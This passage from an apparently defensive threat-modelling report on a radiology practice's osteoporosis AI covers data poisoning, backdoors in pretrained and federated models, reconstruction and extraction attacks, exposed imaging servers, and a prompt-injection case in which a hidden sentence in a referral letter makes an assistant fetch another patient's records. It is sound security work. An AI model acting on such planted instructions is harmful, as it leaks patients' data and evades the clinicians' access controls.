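- **The task is different.** Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, switch language or obey harmful requests. A classifier only has to change one answer to another, which might take fewer examples, and how many it takes probably depends on how conspicuous the trigger is.
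- **Access is harder.** NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the vaccine study, blames the problem on language models' dependence on unverified text from the internet, where anyone can publish. To reach the practice's own X-rays and labels, an attacker needs an account, a bribe or a break-in.
- **The training set is much smaller.** If the practice had 2,000 X-rays, 250 poisoned ones would make up an eighth of them. Someone who checked 20 at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of coming across at least one, though not necessarily of recognising it. With 250 in a million, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent.

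ENISA advises the practice to collect several years of images so that a few altered records would have little effect. This should help against label flipping if the attacker can change only a fixed number of labels, but it is much less certain to help against a backdoor. ENISA acknowledges that a larger database also exposes more patients' data to theft.

### Where the attacker gets in

How a hospital gets its model determines who can prevent poisoning. Jaal and Bahsi distinguish between models an organisation develops itself, models it obtains from others and installs, and outside services it queries over the internet. The radiology practice combines the first two, because it downloads a network and retrains it. The table compares the practice with a hospital that buys a finished product.

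| Entry point | Who controls it at the radiology practice | Who controls it for a bought product |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The practice | The supplier |
| Public datasets | The publisher of the pre-trained network, which chose them | The supplier, which chooses them |
| Pre-trained model | Its publisher; the practice chooses which one to download | The supplier |
| Model registry | The practice and its cloud provider | The supplier, and the hospital if it stores its own copy |
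| Retraining on clinical data | The practice | The supplier, using records from hospitals |
| Federated learning | Not used | Each hospital for its own data; the coordinator for the shared model |

**Labelling.** A malicious radiologist or an intruder can enter false labels. Both the initial tests and later performance checks could miss them if the same process supplies the labels for training and checking, as in Jaal and Bahsi's system. The practice should therefore keep a separate set of images with checked labels that the labelling staff cannot change.

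The practice's own X-rays are not public, but the network it downloads was trained on billions of public images that the practice cannot inspect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. The estimate does not cover medical images, but even a well-known public source can be open to tampering. A hospital buying a product can ask the supplier which datasets it used and how it checked them.

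**Pre-trained models.** The practice retrains only the last layers, so a backdoor in the earlier layers would remain. If those earlier layers turned every image with the trigger into nearly the same internal values, the new last layers would give all such images similar scores, apart from the influence of age, sex and BMI. The attacker could not be sure in advance whether the scores would be high or low, but could find out by trying the trigger on the finished system.

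The practice would need to test the downloaded network for backdoors both before and after retraining it, because *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pre-trained image networks that fine-tuning activates.

An intruder who gets past the model registry's access controls can replace the stored model with a malicious one. The attacker can prepare the replacement on another computer with as many poisoned images as necessary, so the number needed doesn't limit the attack. Jaal and Bahsi also include the transfer of the finished model to the registry in their analysis, because an attacker could alter the model on the way.

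The replacement could pass an ordinary accuracy test. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts. Testing accuracy after each update therefore does not replace verifying that the radiology practice is using the model file the data scientists approved. A model file can also contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it.

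**Retraining on clinical data.** A thief who uses a radiologist's password to enter false diagnoses corrupts the labels for the next retraining. This could also cause the model to be retrained sooner, because if the practice monitors the model by comparing its scores with radiologists' diagnoses, the false diagnoses would make it look less accurate.

**Federated learning** lets hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The standard method, FedAvg, averages these changes, counting hospitals with more data more heavily. If ten hospitals have equal amounts of data, each change counts for a tenth. A dishonest hospital could cancel this out by making its own change ten times as large, unless the coordinator limits the size of changes.

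The coordinator cannot see the images behind a change, because federated learning is designed to keep them private. *Secure yet fragile* tested attacks in which some participants plant a backdoor. With FedAvg, the attack success rate reached 99.93 per cent on tissue slides and 100 per cent on images of kidney cells. FedPer, which keeps part of the model separate at each hospital, blocked the attack completely on abdominal scans but was highly vulnerable on the kidney cells. A hospital that joins such a project should therefore ask how the coordinator tested the method on the type of image the hospital uses. Even if the hospital secures its own records, another member's poisoned changes would reach it through the shared model.

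### Poisoning without an intruder

The retraining data can also be corrupted without an attack. In ENISA's design, the radiologist sees the model's probability before making the diagnosis, and the practice may later use that diagnosis as a label. ENISA warns of automation bias, in which radiologists trust the model too much and gradually lose their own skill. If a radiologist accepts a false low score, the model's mistake becomes a "correct" label for training the next version.

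Suppose 1,000 patients have osteoporosis and the model detects 900 of them. Radiologists would detect 80 of the other 100 if they did not see the model's score. The table assumes that they confirm all 900 cases the model detected, and shows what happens if the low score sometimes persuades them to change a correct diagnosis to "normal". The practice calculates the detection rate from the radiologists' diagnoses.

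*Illustration: invented figures; the model's true detection rate is 90 per cent*

| How often the low score changes a correct diagnosis | Diseased patients with the label "normal" | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 900 of 980 (91.8%) |
| Half the time | 60 | 900 of 940 (95.7%) |
| Always | 100 | 900 of 900 (100%) |

The model appears to perform better the more radiologists trust it. The false labels are concentrated on the kinds of X-ray the model already gets wrong, so retraining reinforces its mistakes, much as deliberate label flipping would. High measured performance could delay retraining, but the model would keep missing the same patients in the meantime. The severity of the problem depends on how often radiologists defer to the score, and ENISA gives no figures for this.

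An analyst who uses STRIDE could easily miss wrong labels in the retraining database, even if there were many. The radiologist believes the diagnosis is correct, and nobody impersonates the radiologist or alters a record without authority, so the analyst may find no threat in any of the six categories. Mauri and Damiani's asset-based method is more likely to find the wrong labels, because the team asks how labelled data could fail before it asks who might be responsible.

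The practice could have radiologists record a first reading before the workstation shows the score, and use only that reading for retraining. This would take extra time, and the practice wanted the model partly to save time. It could instead collect these first readings for a random sample of patients, or compare a sample of diagnoses with bone density scans. The historical X-rays also help, because they date from before the practice used AI. If radiologists label them without seeing a score, the practice can use some as a test set that the model has not influenced, although the practice would need to add new images as its scanners and patients change.

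## What can leak, be shut down or be disputed afterwards?

A model that gives correct scores can still expose patients' records, go offline during a clinic, or leave nobody able to prove what score it gave. In STRIDE these are information disclosure, denial of service and repudiation. Elevation of privilege often comes before them, because an intruder who gains extra rights can read, stop or erase almost anything.

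### Imaging servers open to the internet

An attacker can get patients' X-rays without tricking a model if the server that stores them answers requests from anyone. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers in January 2026 by sending harmless DICOM requests to addresses across the internet. They used the five ports (numbered entry points) where they most expected to find DICOM software.

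| Result of the scan | Machines |
|---|---|
| Seemed to offer DICOM | 6,646 |
| Removed as decoys or other false positives | 2,625 |
| Refused the connection | 42 |
| Accepted it without a password or encryption | 3,979 |
| Of these, ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely | 1,551 |

Many of the false positives were probably honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. Counts that include honeypots are too high, so the 1,849 servers Mirsky and colleagues found in a quick search can't be used to measure how fast the problem has grown.

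Not all of the 3,979 machines are hospital servers leaking patient data. Yaben and colleagues stopped as soon as a server confirmed that it was working, so they never saw any patient data, and they could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. They consider it unethical to retrieve records, but they cite an earlier scan that did so and found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 open servers. It therefore seems unlikely that most such machines hold only test data. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems in Britain that answered DICOM requests from the internet.

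Yaben and colleagues also ran two honeypots for 324 days to see who would try to access them. They recorded 15 attempts to list every patient, and each one obtained all 50 invented records. Twelve came from an academic institution that says on its website it only carries out non-malicious scans. Only three sources tried to take data in almost a year. Yaben and colleagues think that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left, which is plausible because a public search engine had labelled both as honeypots, but the low number could also mean that few people were looking.

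The main control is to take the server off the internet. Staff who need remote access can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them log in before they can reach the server. The next controls are passwords and encryption. When Yaben and colleagues installed six products from five vendors, none required a login for DICOM connections.

Someone outside the building should test the control by scanning the hospital's addresses after every change to the network. A hospital should not rely on warnings from researchers. Yaben and colleagues reported the open servers and scanned again in May, but fewer than 5 per cent of the changes since April had made a server meaningfully safer.

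### What the model reveals about its training data

A trained model can leak too, because its weights retain traces of individual training images. In membership inference, the attacker already has a patient's X-ray and wants to know whether the practice used it to train the model. Networks tend to be more confident about images from their training set, so in the simplest attack, the attacker submits the X-ray and guesses that it was in the training set if the model gives the correct diagnosis a high enough probability. In a stronger attack, the attacker trains many stand-in models, some with the X-ray and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles.

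The harm from discovering that someone's data is in the training set depends on who else is in it. The osteoporosis model is trained on both healthy and diseased patients, so the discovery reveals only that the person was once a patient of the practice. If a model were trained only on people with HIV, the same discovery would reveal a diagnosis.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that membership inference has very little practical relevance, because the attacker must already hold the record and learns only whether it was in the training data. Their argument is fair for the osteoporosis system. They worry more about reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers the image itself.

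The attack they tested is one that the coordinator of a federated learning project could carry out. Suppose that the model's first layer multiplies the image *x* by weights *W* and adds constants *b*, giving *z* = *Wx* + *b*. For any row *i* of the layer, the gradients of the loss *L* are:

∂*L*/∂*Wᵢ* = (∂*L*/∂*zᵢ*) · *x* and ∂*L*/∂*bᵢ* = ∂*L*/∂*zᵢ*

A coordinator who receives both can divide the first by the second to get *x*, the patient's image, pixel for pixel. This works if the hospital computes the gradient on one image at a time, and a dishonest coordinator can instruct it to do so. With many images in a batch, the gradients add up and are much harder to separate. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), reports that a normal batch of 3,328 images cut the share of recovered images from nearly all to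 under 5 per cent on one dataset.

The radiology practice trains its model alone and does not share its gradients. An attacker would have to control the retraining job to see them, and could then copy the X-rays directly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way of training a model that limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models:

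Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality to mean that an observer learns the same about a patient with or without the patient's record. This in effect requires both numbers to be zero, and a model that met that standard for every record would learn nothing from its training data.

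The definition limits every possible membership attack. An attacker has to decide which models to answer "member" for, and those models form a set *S*. If *D* contains the patient and *D′* does not, the left side is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies. The probability on the right is its false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. So:

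TPR ≤ *e^ε* · FPR + *δ*

Applying the same argument to the answer "not a member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − *e*^(−*ε*) · (1 − FPR − *δ*). The table uses whichever limit is lower.

*The most an attacker can achieve with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a negligible δ*

| *ε* | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

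Suppose an attacker has X-rays of 10,000 people and tries to work out which 1,000 of them are in the training set. If the attack wrongly picks 90 of the other 9,000, differential privacy with *ε* = 1 limits it to about 27 correct picks at most, so most of its picks are wrong. With *ε* = 8, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that makes the same 90 errors and identifies all 1,000.

To get the guarantee, the training program computes the gradient for each image separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of an unusual patient. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise to hide the influence that remains, and updates the weights.

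A mistake in the program can break the privacy guarantee without affecting the model's accuracy, so the practice should have the program audited. The auditors train many models with and without a chosen record and run a membership attack on them. If the attack finds 10 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, *ε* must be at least ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3, and a claim of *ε* = 1 is false. A real audit also has to allow for sampling error. A failed attack proves less, because someone may later find a better one.

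### The loss of accuracy

Ziller and colleagues measured how much this protection reduces model performance on three collections of medical images. RadImageNet has over 1.3 million scans of several kinds, HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and MSD Liver has 131 CT scans in which the model has to outline tumours. For the first two, the score is a correlation in which 0 means guesswork and 100 is perfect. For the third, the score is how much the model's outline overlaps the true one.

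| Privacy budget | RadImageNet | HAM10000 | MSD Liver (tumours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 28.4 |
| *ε* = 10⁹ (10¹² for RadImageNet) | 70.8 | 52.0 | 29.7 |
| *ε* = 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| *ε* = 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 1.0 |

Models trained on the largest image collection lost little performance even with a privacy budget of *ε* = 1, while those trained on the two small collections became almost useless. Smaller collections usually need more noise for the same privacy budget because each image makes up a larger share of the training data.

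The privacy budget of a billion in the second row is too large to guarantee any privacy, yet the reconstruction attack failed on every image and accuracy barely fell. Without differential privacy, the attack succeeded on every image. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

"Negligent" is too strong for a practice that never shares its gradients. The result also depends on the choice of attack. The 2023 version acknowledges that future attacks might do better and warns that the result doesn't justify an arbitrarily large privacy budget. Its guarantees also apply to each image, not each patient. If a patient contributed five X-rays, a budget of 1 per image could give the patient a guarantee as weak as a budget of 5.

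Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues note in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* that earlier research found private training reduced fairness as well as accuracy. This makes sense because limiting each record's influence makes it harder for a model to learn from a small group, such as young men with osteoporosis.

The radiology practice probably has fewer images than HAM10000, so a small privacy budget could cause many missed diagnoses. The practice might lose less accuracy than Ziller and colleagues did, because it retrains only the last layers of a network, whereas they trained their models from scratch. It could try a large budget and measure the effect on its own test images. But differential privacy does not protect X-rays stored in a database, and a thief would rather steal those than reconstruct them from a model.

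### Copying the model

Model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers to queries, would be unusually easy here if the practice had retrained only the final layer. Anyone can download the earlier layers and compute their output for an image. If *h* is that output together with the patient's age, sex and BMI, the model's probability *p* satisfies:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *h* + *b*

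Only the weights *w* and the constant *b* are secret. If the public layers produce 512 numbers, there are 515 weights and one constant, and an attacker can solve for them with 516 sufficiently varied queries that return exact answers. The practice retrained more than one layer, so a real attacker would need more queries, but perhaps far fewer than if all the network's layers were secret.

The copy would let an attacker compute exact gradients and prepare adversarial X-rays without sending the practice's server another query.

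ENISA recommends reducing the information available about the model. The practice could round the probability to the nearest whole per cent, which would make the equations inexact without taking away anything the radiologist needs. It should also limit the number of queries per account, since there is no reason for a workstation that normally sends 60 images a day to send 5,000.

To test these limits, a colleague can try to copy the model using a radiologist's account. The practice compares the copy's answers with the original's on new X-rays and checks whether the unusual traffic raised an alert. Rounding and limits slow extraction but can't prevent it, because every useful answer reveals something about the model.

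### The attack on Synnovis

The ransomware attack on Synnovis, a London pathology company, began on 3 June 2024. Although it did not involve AI, it is one of the best-documented examples of what happens to patients when a diagnostic service stops.

According to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures by late September. The hospitals also could not match blood to individual patients, so they used type O, which is safe for almost everyone. This contributed to a national shortage, according to Pathology in Practice's *Synnovis cyberattack*.

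One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the ransomware attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

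Counts of the other harm vary. The first two rows below come from Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) and the third from Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack*.

| Count | Severe | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local NHS figures, November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| NHS data obtained by Bloomberg, reported January 2025 | 2 | 11 | over 120 |
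| NHS managers, a year after the attack | 1 | 14 | 155 |

The figures probably differ because hospitals were still investigating and because staff have to judge whether a delay caused an injury. By each count, well over a hundred patients were harmed, and most of the harm was minor.

Recovery took months. In the sixteenth week, the two trusts still postponed 11 appointments and procedures, although services were close to normal. Synnovis' *Update on Cyber Incident* (2024) reported on 18 December that users had almost all of their services back, after five months of work that began with the most clinically urgent systems. The company rebuilt more than 75 applications, and none of the equipment involved in the attack remains in use, according to PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025). A recovery plan based on cleaning infected machines and switching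 them back on may be far too optimistic.

The attackers also published over 400 gigabytes of stolen data, so the attack was information disclosure too. Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* says that Synnovis took nearly 18 months to work out what the attackers had taken. One trust then found that the data included details of just under 30,000 of its patients.

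### When only the model stops

An attacker can also disable the model server, usually by flooding it with requests, while the rest of the practice keeps running. The server slows down well before it stops. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, and the server can handle *μ* per minute on average, queueing theory gives an average time per request of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) minutes.

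*Illustration: an invented server that can score 60 images a minute and receives 6 genuine ones*

| False requests per minute | Average time for a score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 seconds |
| 48 | 10 seconds |
| 53 | 60 seconds |
| 54 or more | Grows without limit |

A few requests that need a lot of computation can do the same damage. The osteoporosis network needs about the same amount of computation for every image, although an enormous file could take a long time to open. A language model needs more for longer texts, so one request can use as much computation as hundreds of ordinary ones. If the cloud provider adds servers automatically to keep up, the practice may stay online but receive a huge bill.

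In the osteoporosis system, only the workstation should send requests, so the server can reject requests from anywhere else before opening the image. It can also limit file sizes, requests per account and time per request. The practice should test these limits by flooding a copy of the server and checking that genuine requests still get an answer in time, because flooding the real server could cause an outage.

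How the workstation displays a missing score matters more than server speed. If it shows a probability of 0 or leaves the previous patient's score on the screen, an outage can lead to a missed diagnosis. The workstation should state plainly that there is no score.

The radiologist can then read the X-ray unaided, though perhaps more slowly. Suppose 60 X-rays arrive each day and the radiologist can read only 48 without the model. After a five-day outage, 60 are waiting. If the radiologist can read 65 a day once the model returns, clearing the backlog takes another 12 days. A practice that has hired fewer radiologists because of the model would find an outage harder to manage.

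A downtime drill shows whether the fallback works. The practice could hold two kinds, one without the model and one without the workstation or the stored images, since ransomware would probably take out all three. During each drill, it should:

1. Measure how long staff take to notice the failure and switch to the fallback.
2. Have radiologists read a set of X-rays with known diagnoses unaided, and count the missed cases.
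3. Restore the system from backups onto clean machines, and time it.
4. Check that staff add the results written on paper to the right patients' files afterwards.

The second step tests whether radiologists have lost skill by relying on the model, as ENISA fears they could. Synnovis's experience suggests also asking whether the fallback depends on something that other hospitals would need at the same time. The London hospitals' fallback depended on type O blood. The practice might rely on a neighbouring clinic that has agreed to read its X-rays but uses the same cloud provider.

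### Proving what happened

In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.9, the radiologist diagnosed healthy bone, and the patient later broke a hip. Two years after the fracture, a court wants to know what the radiologist saw. The practice can answer only if it recorded the relevant details at the time.

| What the log should hold | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| A hash of the exact image that the model received, with the age, sex and BMI | Whether the stored X-ray and details are the ones that the model scored |
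| The versions of the model and the image software | Which model to run again |
| The threshold for flagging a patient | Whether the software should have shown a warning |
| The model's output | What probability the server returned |
| What the workstation displayed, to which account and when | Whether the score reached the radiologist's screen before the diagnosis |
| The radiologist's diagnosis and any later changes | Who decided what, and in what order |

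A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing even one pixel of an X-ray changes its hash, but nobody can rebuild the image from the hash, so the practice has to keep the X-ray too. The threshold matters if the software turns probabilities into warnings. A score of 0.45 produces a warning with a threshold of 0.4 but not with 0.5, and a practice may change the threshold between the diagnosis and the trial.

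ENISA's list of what the patient-file database holds omits the model's version and the patient's sex, which the model also uses. The practice retrains its model, so an expert who doesn't know the version might run the old X-ray through a newer model and get a different score.

The log also has to resist people who want to change it. In a hash chain, each entry *rᵢ* gets a hash that depends on the one before it:

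*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.2, that entry's hash no longer matches, and correcting the hash causes a mismatch in the next entry. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from that point on. The practice should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor or insurer, who can compare it with the log later. If it does so every night, someone could still alter that day's entries undetected before the hash is sent.

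To check the log, an auditor recalculates the whole chain and compares it with the outsider's copies. The practice should test the checking program by changing one entry in a copy of the log, deleting another, swapping two and cutting off the end. The program should detect all four changes. A more demanding test is to pick an old diagnosis at random and ask someone who was not involved in it to reconstruct it from the records.

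A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but it doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them. The software running Yaben and colleagues' honeypots recorded 23,405 DICOM sessions, but only 4,998 remained after they removed ordinary network noise. A hash chain would have preserved the mistaken entries too. A log also cannot prove that the radiologist read a number on the screen. Asking radiologists to confirm each high score with a click would give better evidence, although people soon click without looking.

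### Files that run code

Model files in Python's pickle format, which many machine learning programs have used, can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens them. If the practice downloaded a malicious model in that format, the attacker's code would run with all the permissions of the retraining job and could read every training X-ray.

The practice should prefer a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout, such as safetensors. If a publisher offers only the older kind, the practice can convert the file on an isolated machine that has no patient data, passwords or network connection. A digital signature can show who published a file, but not that the file is harmless. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists only of numbers.

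The data scientists can test the protection with a harmless file that tries to create an empty document when opened. The retraining job should refuse to load it. In case a dangerous file gets past that check, they should then run the same code inside the job's environment and check that it cannot reach the databases of names or the internet.

Ordinary imaging software can have similar flaws. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues found 420 servers running what was then the latest version of DCMTK, a free toolkit for handling DICOM. Soon after their April scan, someone disclosed a flaw in that version that let attackers run their own code remotely. A hospital that had installed every update would still have been exposed. About 700 other servers had older versions with a comparable flaw that had been public since 2022. Isolating servers limits the damage from flaws that are not yet known and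 so can't be fixed by updates.

### Accounts with too many rights

Programs log in to databases with their own accounts, called service accounts. Sharing one powerful account among all programs is convenient, but a flaw in any of them then exposes everything that account can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the rights it needs.

| Program | What it needs | What it should not be able to do |
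|---|---|---|
| Model server | Read the approved model; receive images and return scores | Open the databases; replace the model |
| Retraining job | Read the training images and labels; save a new model for review | Read patients' names; put the new model into use |
| Workstation | Request scores; add new records | Download the training images; delete old records |
| Logging program | Add entries | Change or delete entries |

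The right-hand column also serves as a test plan. A tester uses each account to attempt every action forbidden to it, and every attempt should fail. The practice should repeat the test after every software change, because people often grant extra rights to fix an urgent problem and forget to remove them.

Assistants based on language models make leaks harder to prevent, because a sentence hidden in a referral letter could cause the assistant to fetch another patient's records. If the assistant had its own account with access to every file, the request would be valid and the database would return the records. Whoever wrote the letter would have used the assistant's access rights without logging in.

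Telling the assistant to ignore such sentences is a weak control, as the failed defences in Clusmann and colleagues' experiment suggest. The database has to enforce the limits. It could let the assistant open only the file of the patient on the radiologist's screen, with only that radiologist's access rights. Before any change to a record, the workstation could show the radiologist the exact old and new values and wait for approval. The assistant should also have no way to send data outside the practice, even if it wrongly follows an instruction to do so.

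The practice can test this with letters about invented patients that contain harmless hidden instructions, such as a request to open a second invented file. The assistant will probably refuse some of them, but the tester should check the log to see which requests the database allowed. To find out whether the limits hold when the assistant is fooled, the tester can send the forbidden request directly from the assistant's account.

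## How are threats ranked by harm to patients, and what do regulators ask to see?

STRIDE gave the radiology practice 28 example threats in no particular order. A threat's category is a poor guide to its urgency. For example, changing a training label and changing one patient's score are both tampering, but the first could harm hundreds of patients. The practice therefore needs a separate method to decide which threats to deal with first.

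### Scoring threats with DREAD

Early on, Microsoft used DREAD alongside STRIDE to score threats. A rater gives each threat a number from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works again), exploitability (how easy the attack is), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker would find the weakness). The threat's score is the average of the five numbers.

Mauri and Damiani used DREAD on their solar power system. They scored tampering with the training data at 4.4, or medium risk, but explained few of the individual ratings. The table compares their ratings with those of two invented raters at the radiology practice. The first trusts the radiologist to catch most wrong scores, while the second considers every patient a poisoned model would score wrongly.

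| Rater | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, solar plant | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Trusts the radiologist | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Thinks of all later patients | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |

Both invented raters gave reasonable scores, yet the scores are three points apart. Even a small disagreement can change the ranking. Mauri and Damiani scored spoofing of the same data at 4.0, so the first rater's lower damage score is enough to put tampering below spoofing.

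Averaging the scores can also rank a deadly threat too low. A threat that could kill a patient, scoring 10 for damage and 2 for everything else, averages 3.6, which is lower than the average for tampering with solar panel data.

Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD's subjectivity can produce inconsistent results and that experts no longer recommend using it alone, but they keep it for quick first assessments. As a partial remedy, they suggest using the severity score from the failure analysis as the minimum for DREAD severity. A medical team should adopt that rule because it stops a low average from hiding a fatal outcome.

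### CVSS and the MITRE rubric

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard across the software industry, gives the rater less freedom. The rater picks from fixed options for factors such as where an attacker can act from (the internet, the local network or only the same room) and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability would each be lost (high, low or none). A formula then turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10.

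These options suit an office better than a hospital, where it is unclear what a "low" loss of integrity would mean for an X-ray. MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, which the FDA qualified as a tool for manufacturers in October 2020, adds questions to guide each choice, such as whether the flaw could affect diagnosis or treatment.

If anyone on the practice's local network could alter X-rays in transit without a password, an IT specialist might see one changed file and choose "low" for integrity, which gives a score of 4.3. A rater who remembers that the diagnosis depends on the X-ray would choose "high", which gives 6.5.

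CVSS scores known flaws, so it is less suited to a threat such as a dishonest radiologist than to an outdated image viewer. It also measures damage to data and services, not to people. In version 3, a flaw that let anyone on the internet silently change diagnoses, without exposing data or stopping the service, could have a base score of at most 8.6, below the 9.0 needed for a "critical" rating.

### From a security flaw to an injury

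ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, starts from the patient. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Its guidance splits the probability into two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the probability that this situation then injures someone. A manufacturer can use repair records to estimate *P*₁ for a cable that wears out.

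According to FDA's final guidance of 3 February 2026, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, neither past incidents nor modelling gives a usable probability of an attack, because attackers look for weaknesses. The guidance describes a software fault that may be acceptable when clinicians run into it only occasionally, but that an attacker could find a way to trigger continuously. Similarly, noise on an X-ray is far more dangerous when an attacker has calculated it than when it is ordinary noise.

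The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to assess exploitability, or how easily someone could use the weakness. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a milder one. The assessment has to cover the product's whole life, because a flaw that a hired tester can exploit today will probably be easier for criminals to exploit in five years.

Exploitability replaces only *P*₁. How often a false score leads to an injury is still a clinical question, which experiments can help to answer. This is one reason to assess security and safety separately, with a stated method for passing risks from the security assessment to the safety assessment. The FDA recommends this approach and refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), TIR57 and SW96, on how to connect the two assessments.

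### ENISA's ratings, and a case that reverses one

ENISA rated how much the osteoporosis system depends on each of four security properties:

| Property | Rating | ENISA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Critical | Altered data could cause a wrong diagnosis and wrong treatment |
| Confidentiality | Critical | The system handles medical data about identifiable people |
| Traceability | High | The practice must be able to show who did what, including in court |
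| Availability | Low | A radiologist can read the X-rays unaided for a few days |

These ratings are sensible as a description of the model, but they affect which threats the analysis finds. None of ENISA's 13 threats is a loss of service, so an analyst who started from that list would miss ransomware. ENISA also rates the severity of each possible impact, and it rates permanent injury, lawsuits and damage to the practice's reputation all as "high". A team ranking threats by harm to patients has to separate injury from the legal and reputational impacts.

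The low rating for availability depends on the disease. Osteoporosis develops over years, but a stroke has to be treated within hours. A stroke-triage tool looks for a blocked artery in a brain scan and alerts a specialist. *Time Is Brain—Quantified* (Saver, 2006) estimated that a typical untreated stroke of this kind destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute, so a patient would lose 38 million during a 20-minute delay. If a hospital has come to rely on the alerts, even a short outage could leave a patient disabled. Staff might not notice the outage, because they also receive no alerts when no patient is having a stroke.

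CVSS can represent this difference because each user can specify how much a property matters locally. For example, a flaw might let anyone on the local network crash the software.

| Setting | Importance of availability | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| No setting specified | Not stated | 6.5 |
| Osteoporosis tool | Low | 4.7 |
| Stroke-triage tool | High | 8.3 |

### Does the radiologist's own reading protect the patient?

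ENISA argues that a wrong score does less harm here because the model only assists the radiologist, who also draws on medical knowledge and experience. In ISO 14971 terms, ENISA is claiming that *P*₂ is low. It is less confident elsewhere, where it warns about automation bias and describes a radiologist who trusts the algorithm so much that the AI in effect makes the diagnosis.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each image had a suggestion that seemed to come from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

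| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when given a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how well the same people would have rated those images without advice, or how many of the errors the advice caused.

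Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI results in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results the first time. The other three times they saw invented AI results, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays.

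| Condition | Missed cases (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7 | 51.4 |
| AI result only | 33.0 | 86.0 |
| AI result with suspicious areas outlined | 20.7 | 80.5 |

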